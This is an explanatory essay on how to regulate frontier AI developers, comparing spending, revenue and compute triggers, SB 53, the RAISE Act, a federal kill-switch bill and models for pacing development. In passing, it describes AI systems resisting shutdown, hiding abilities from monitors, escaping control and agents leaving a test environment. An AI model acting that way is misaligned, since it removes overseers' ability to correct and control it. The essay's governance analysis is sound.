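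A better defence of the UK draft is that much of the evidence concerns machines. An inspector can read an agent's instructions and actions without searching anyone's private messages, and need only question staff when the logs contain an important decision with no approval. Engineers write the instructions, so they would still lose some privacy, but far less than if the inspector watched them.

Checking compliance in other countries is the hardest of the three problems. A British inspector has no right to enter an office in California, and an agreed list of banned tasks would not by itself create that right, as the dispute over Section T of the Iran agreement showed. Scher takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as his model. It lets a member country demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no country has ever used that power.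 More practically, he suggests inspecting the code for all training on large, known clusters of chips, so that a secret project could not use them to scale up its discoveries. A government with a large secret data centre could still avoid these inspections, and Scher considers such data centres the most difficult challenge.

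## Should rules combine targets, or regulate the developer instead?

A ban on named tasks would be easier to check if it covered only the largest developers, but the law would then have to define them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes basing coverage on the company rather than on its models or their uses. Its sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would also address the developer's risky activities as a whole, rather than only named tasks.

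### Why regulate the company?

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any model. A company might let foreign spies steal a secret training algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its safety decisions. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If one model is a skilled agent with no unpublished knowledge of pathogens, and another has that knowledge but little skill at acting on it, each could pass its own test even though running both would be dangerous.

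A rule about models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when companies constantly retrain and recombine their existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found, and report major decisions in between. It would then make no legal difference whether a round of training had produced a new model.

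A trigger based on dangerous abilities also discourages developers from looking for them, because a developer comes under the law only if it finds one. A trigger based on spending doesn't create this incentive, since it covers the developer whatever its tests find.

Rules triggered by uses can affect far too many people. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Users are also unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

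American law already regulates banks largely as companies, since a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what AI developers should have to do. Their duties could range from publishing information to the licensing and constant inspections required in nuclear power. One duty could be to get approval before conducting research that an AI directs, so regulating the company is compatible with a named-task rule.

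Research spending also needs a definition, and a company could dispute how much of its computing counts as research. It could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, though courts and bank regulators have long experience treating companies under common control as one.

### A small dangerous developer and a large harmless one

If five people downloaded a model with public weights and spent $200,000 teaching it to design pathogens, the law would not apply to them, because the threshold in the sample clause is $1 billion. Specialised models can also be cheap to build from scratch. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for only a few weeks on 16 chips.

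Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer". If a manageable number of smaller firms had such models, a second law could cover those firms. If the models spread further, governments might restrict who could possess them, which would seriously reduce personal liberty. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more confidence in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

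The law would apply to a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on a harmless general assistant that is years behind its competitors. It would not apply to a company that spent the same amount only on self-driving cars, because it covers only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks. If the assistant's developer only had to publish reports, a compliance team costing $2 million would add about 0.1% to its research budget. Requiring a nuclear-style licence would be a serious waste. A spending trigger therefore works best with light duties, and any heavier duties should depend on what the company's models can do.

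### Does training compute still work as a trigger?

Training compute is the main alternative to company spending as a basis for thresholds. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend it as a first filter in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. More compute generally produces a more capable model, developers can estimate how much they will use before they start, and a regulator can check the amount afterwards against cloud companies' billing records. Large amounts are also expensive, so a high threshold spares students and small firms.

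Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047, argues that critics' alternatives could be worse for start-ups, because a law that ignored compute and relied only on dangerous abilities would require testing every new model. The article proposes testing models above a compute threshold and restricting only those that prove dangerous. If one generation turns out to be safe, the regulator could raise the threshold for the next.

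The article suggested setting the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. A threshold based on GPT-5's expected compute could have missed GPT-5.

Improvements made after training cause a similar problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that such methods can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. They suggest a safety buffer, meaning a threshold below the level that causes concern. To allow for a 30-fold gain, a regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ operations would have to start at:

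10²⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is only a third of the figure in the EU's AI Act, so the buffer would bring in many ordinary models.

The compute a model uses while answering questions also matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasoned before answering and beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. They believe SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

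In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model, and said that one of the resulting models beat o1-mini on several tests. That model was built on an existing one with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which had learned from 18 trillion tokens. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the two figures together and then by six:

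6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

The distillation itself added little compute, so the small model stayed well below the EU compute threshold. A regulator could also count the large model's compute, but would then have to decide how much of it to attribute to each small model.

Automated AI research makes the counting even harder. A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the new model, and how to count failed training runs, data that another model generated, and models that keep learning after release.

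Legislators can answer some of these questions. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's training total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a distilled copy of a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A regulator might also adjust the compute threshold to account for better algorithms, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the improvement.

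Updating the threshold matters most where officials use it to decide which models to examine at all. Caputo expected EU officials to do this because the AI Office has too few staff to assess every general-purpose model. The 10²⁵ threshold is legally only a presumption, but models below it could get no attention.

Compute is still useful for choosing whom to examine, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues largely agree, describing it as a trigger for further scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept, as an intermediate step, a law that covered a whole company once it had trained a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

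### How American laws mix triggers

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, combines the two approaches. According to the National Law Review, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that most of the duties apply only to large developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* lists these duties. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers.

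In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill with similar figures. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive AI systems.

| Measure | Trigger | Target | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law in California) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks from the developer's models | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, assess risks, report incidents |
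| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | At least $500 million in revenue from AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Harmful or uncontrolled behaviour by the AI | Be able to cut off users and shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days, obey emergency orders |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research | The developer's risky activities as a whole | Left open |

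After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. ArcaMax reported that the federal discussion draft of June 2026, which would have blocked state laws on model development, also used the $500 million revenue test.

Revenue is a worse trigger than research spending for a company that sells nothing yet. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It could have spent enough on research to fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause while avoiding most of SB 53's duties, which depend on revenue.

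The compute figures in SB 53 and the federal bill are close today but will probably move apart. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would then cost:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $139 million

If the rent fell to $1, the cost would be about $69 million. California's law would still cover the model, but the federal bill would not, unless experiments and other development work brought the total above $100 million. A dollar threshold, like the cost test in SB 1047, keeps a law from covering more models as computing gets cheaper, but it also lets a model of the same ability fall outside the law.

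California needs another statute to change its figures, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. According to the California Assembly analysis, they replaced that power with a yearly report that makes recommendations. The federal bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update the bill's definitions within 90 days and then every year.

The federal bill's strongest power depends on what an AI has already done. The Secretary could order a system shut down after it resisted a shutdown, hid its abilities from a monitoring system, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could appeal, but would have to comply during the appeal or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the government act on a prediction of imminent catastrophe.

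Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Yet the draft excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, but the draft doesn't settle this. It also covers only companies that offer the technology to others, so a laboratory could argue that a model it used solely for its own research was exempt. Both gaps are easy to fix, and Congress has time, since the bill, H.R. 9917, was still gaining cosponsors in October, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

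### How would a layered law work?

A drafter could use compute or spending to choose which developers to examine, and capability tests to decide how strict their duties should be. The drafter could also list a few tasks that need approval in advance. Incident rules would apply to everyone.

| Layer | Gap it covers | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or spending | Spares students and small firms from constant testing | A small developer with a dangerous model |
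| Capability tests | Spares large companies with harmless models from heavy duties | Abilities that the tests miss or the model hides |
| Tasks needing approval | Covers the months before there is a finished model to test | Dangerous research that people direct themselves |
| Incident rules for everyone | Cover developers below the size limit | Harm that nobody can undo |

The laboratory in the earlier example, whose model writes the rewards for its successor, would come under the law because of its spending. Tests of its current model might show strong hacking skills. The laboratory would then need tighter security, and it would have to get the regulator's approval before the model changed another reward. A doctoral student who let one small model tune another would have no obligations unless an incident occurred.

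The task list could be much shorter than ControlAI's, because it would apply only to companies whose models had already shown dangerous abilities. It might cover letting an AI design the next frontier model's rewards, safety tests or training, where sabotage would do the most harm.

The law would also need a way to cover a small developer with a dangerous model before the model caused harm. It could copy the European Commission's power to designate individual models, but that power depends on somebody noticing the model, so it would help more with public releases than with private projects.

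The way a law combines its tests affects which systems it covers. Suppose a law has three tests, each of which identifies 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a system must meet all three, the law covers only 73% of dangerous systems (0.9³). If any one is enough, it covers 99.9% of them but also 27% of harmless ones. Real tests tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences would be smaller. But a law that tested only models above a compute threshold would miss every dangerous model below it, however good the tests were.

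Every layer of rules also adds a definition for lawyers to dispute, and companies may have to do the same work several times. After one serious incident, a developer could have to report to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and, if the bills passed, to both the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. These authorities might each define an incident differently. A common form and a single definition would remove much of this burden without weakening any of the rules.

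### Fix the inputs or cap the risk?

If tests show that a laboratory should slow down, the regulator still has to choose how. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares six rules for pacing development:

- **Compute floors:** customers and safety research each get a minimum share of the laboratory's computing, and research to improve capabilities gets the rest.
- **Customer-only pause:** all computing goes to customers for a set time.
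- **Pause with safety:** research on capabilities stops, and safety research gets its computing.
- **Research lag:** the laboratory does AI research only with models that are some months old. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version.
- **Safety floor:** some computing moves from customers to safety research, while research on capabilities continues as before.
- **Risk ceiling:** the danger in any month may not exceed a set level. A laboratory that reaches it must slow down and do more safety research.

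The ceiling limits a result, while the other rules set what goes into development. To enforce the ceiling, outside assessors would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. To enforce most of the other rules, a regulator would need to know how the laboratory used its computing power.

Gan calculates the danger at any moment, called the hazard, as:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

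Adding about 0.69 to *S*, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard. Slower development reduces the monthly danger from advancing, but the laboratory then runs each model for more months.

The main scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering. At full speed, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all intellectual work 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Computing doubles every six months, and an ordinary month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The paper also assumes that laboratories obey the rules and that old safety knowledge still works on new models. Most of these figures are judgments or illustrations. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower odds of catastrophe, typically 5% to 10%.

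Fixed rules make the delay predictable but not the risk. In this scenario, the compute floors delay the last milestone by 12 months however well safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models. In the same case, a research lag raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

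A ceiling, by contrast, would delay development by 12 months if safety research were as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if it were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government that feared a rival might abandon the ceiling long before then.

No plan can meet both a ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69 times or more, one plan can meet both. The paper does not establish whether any plan can between 0.57 and 0.69. In the plan that works, the laboratory spends a year only on safety research. By then its computing has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 0.69, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months.

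A monthly ceiling can also sound safer than it is. The scenario's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together. If the danger stayed at that level for the full 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be:

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77%

The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard is usually below the ceiling, but a limit on total risk would be a clearer promise.

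Gan also tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The compute floors reduced the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety reduced it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. A regulator that cannot yet measure catastrophic risk would therefore do better to move computing into safety research early than to rely on a ceiling, provided it can tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.
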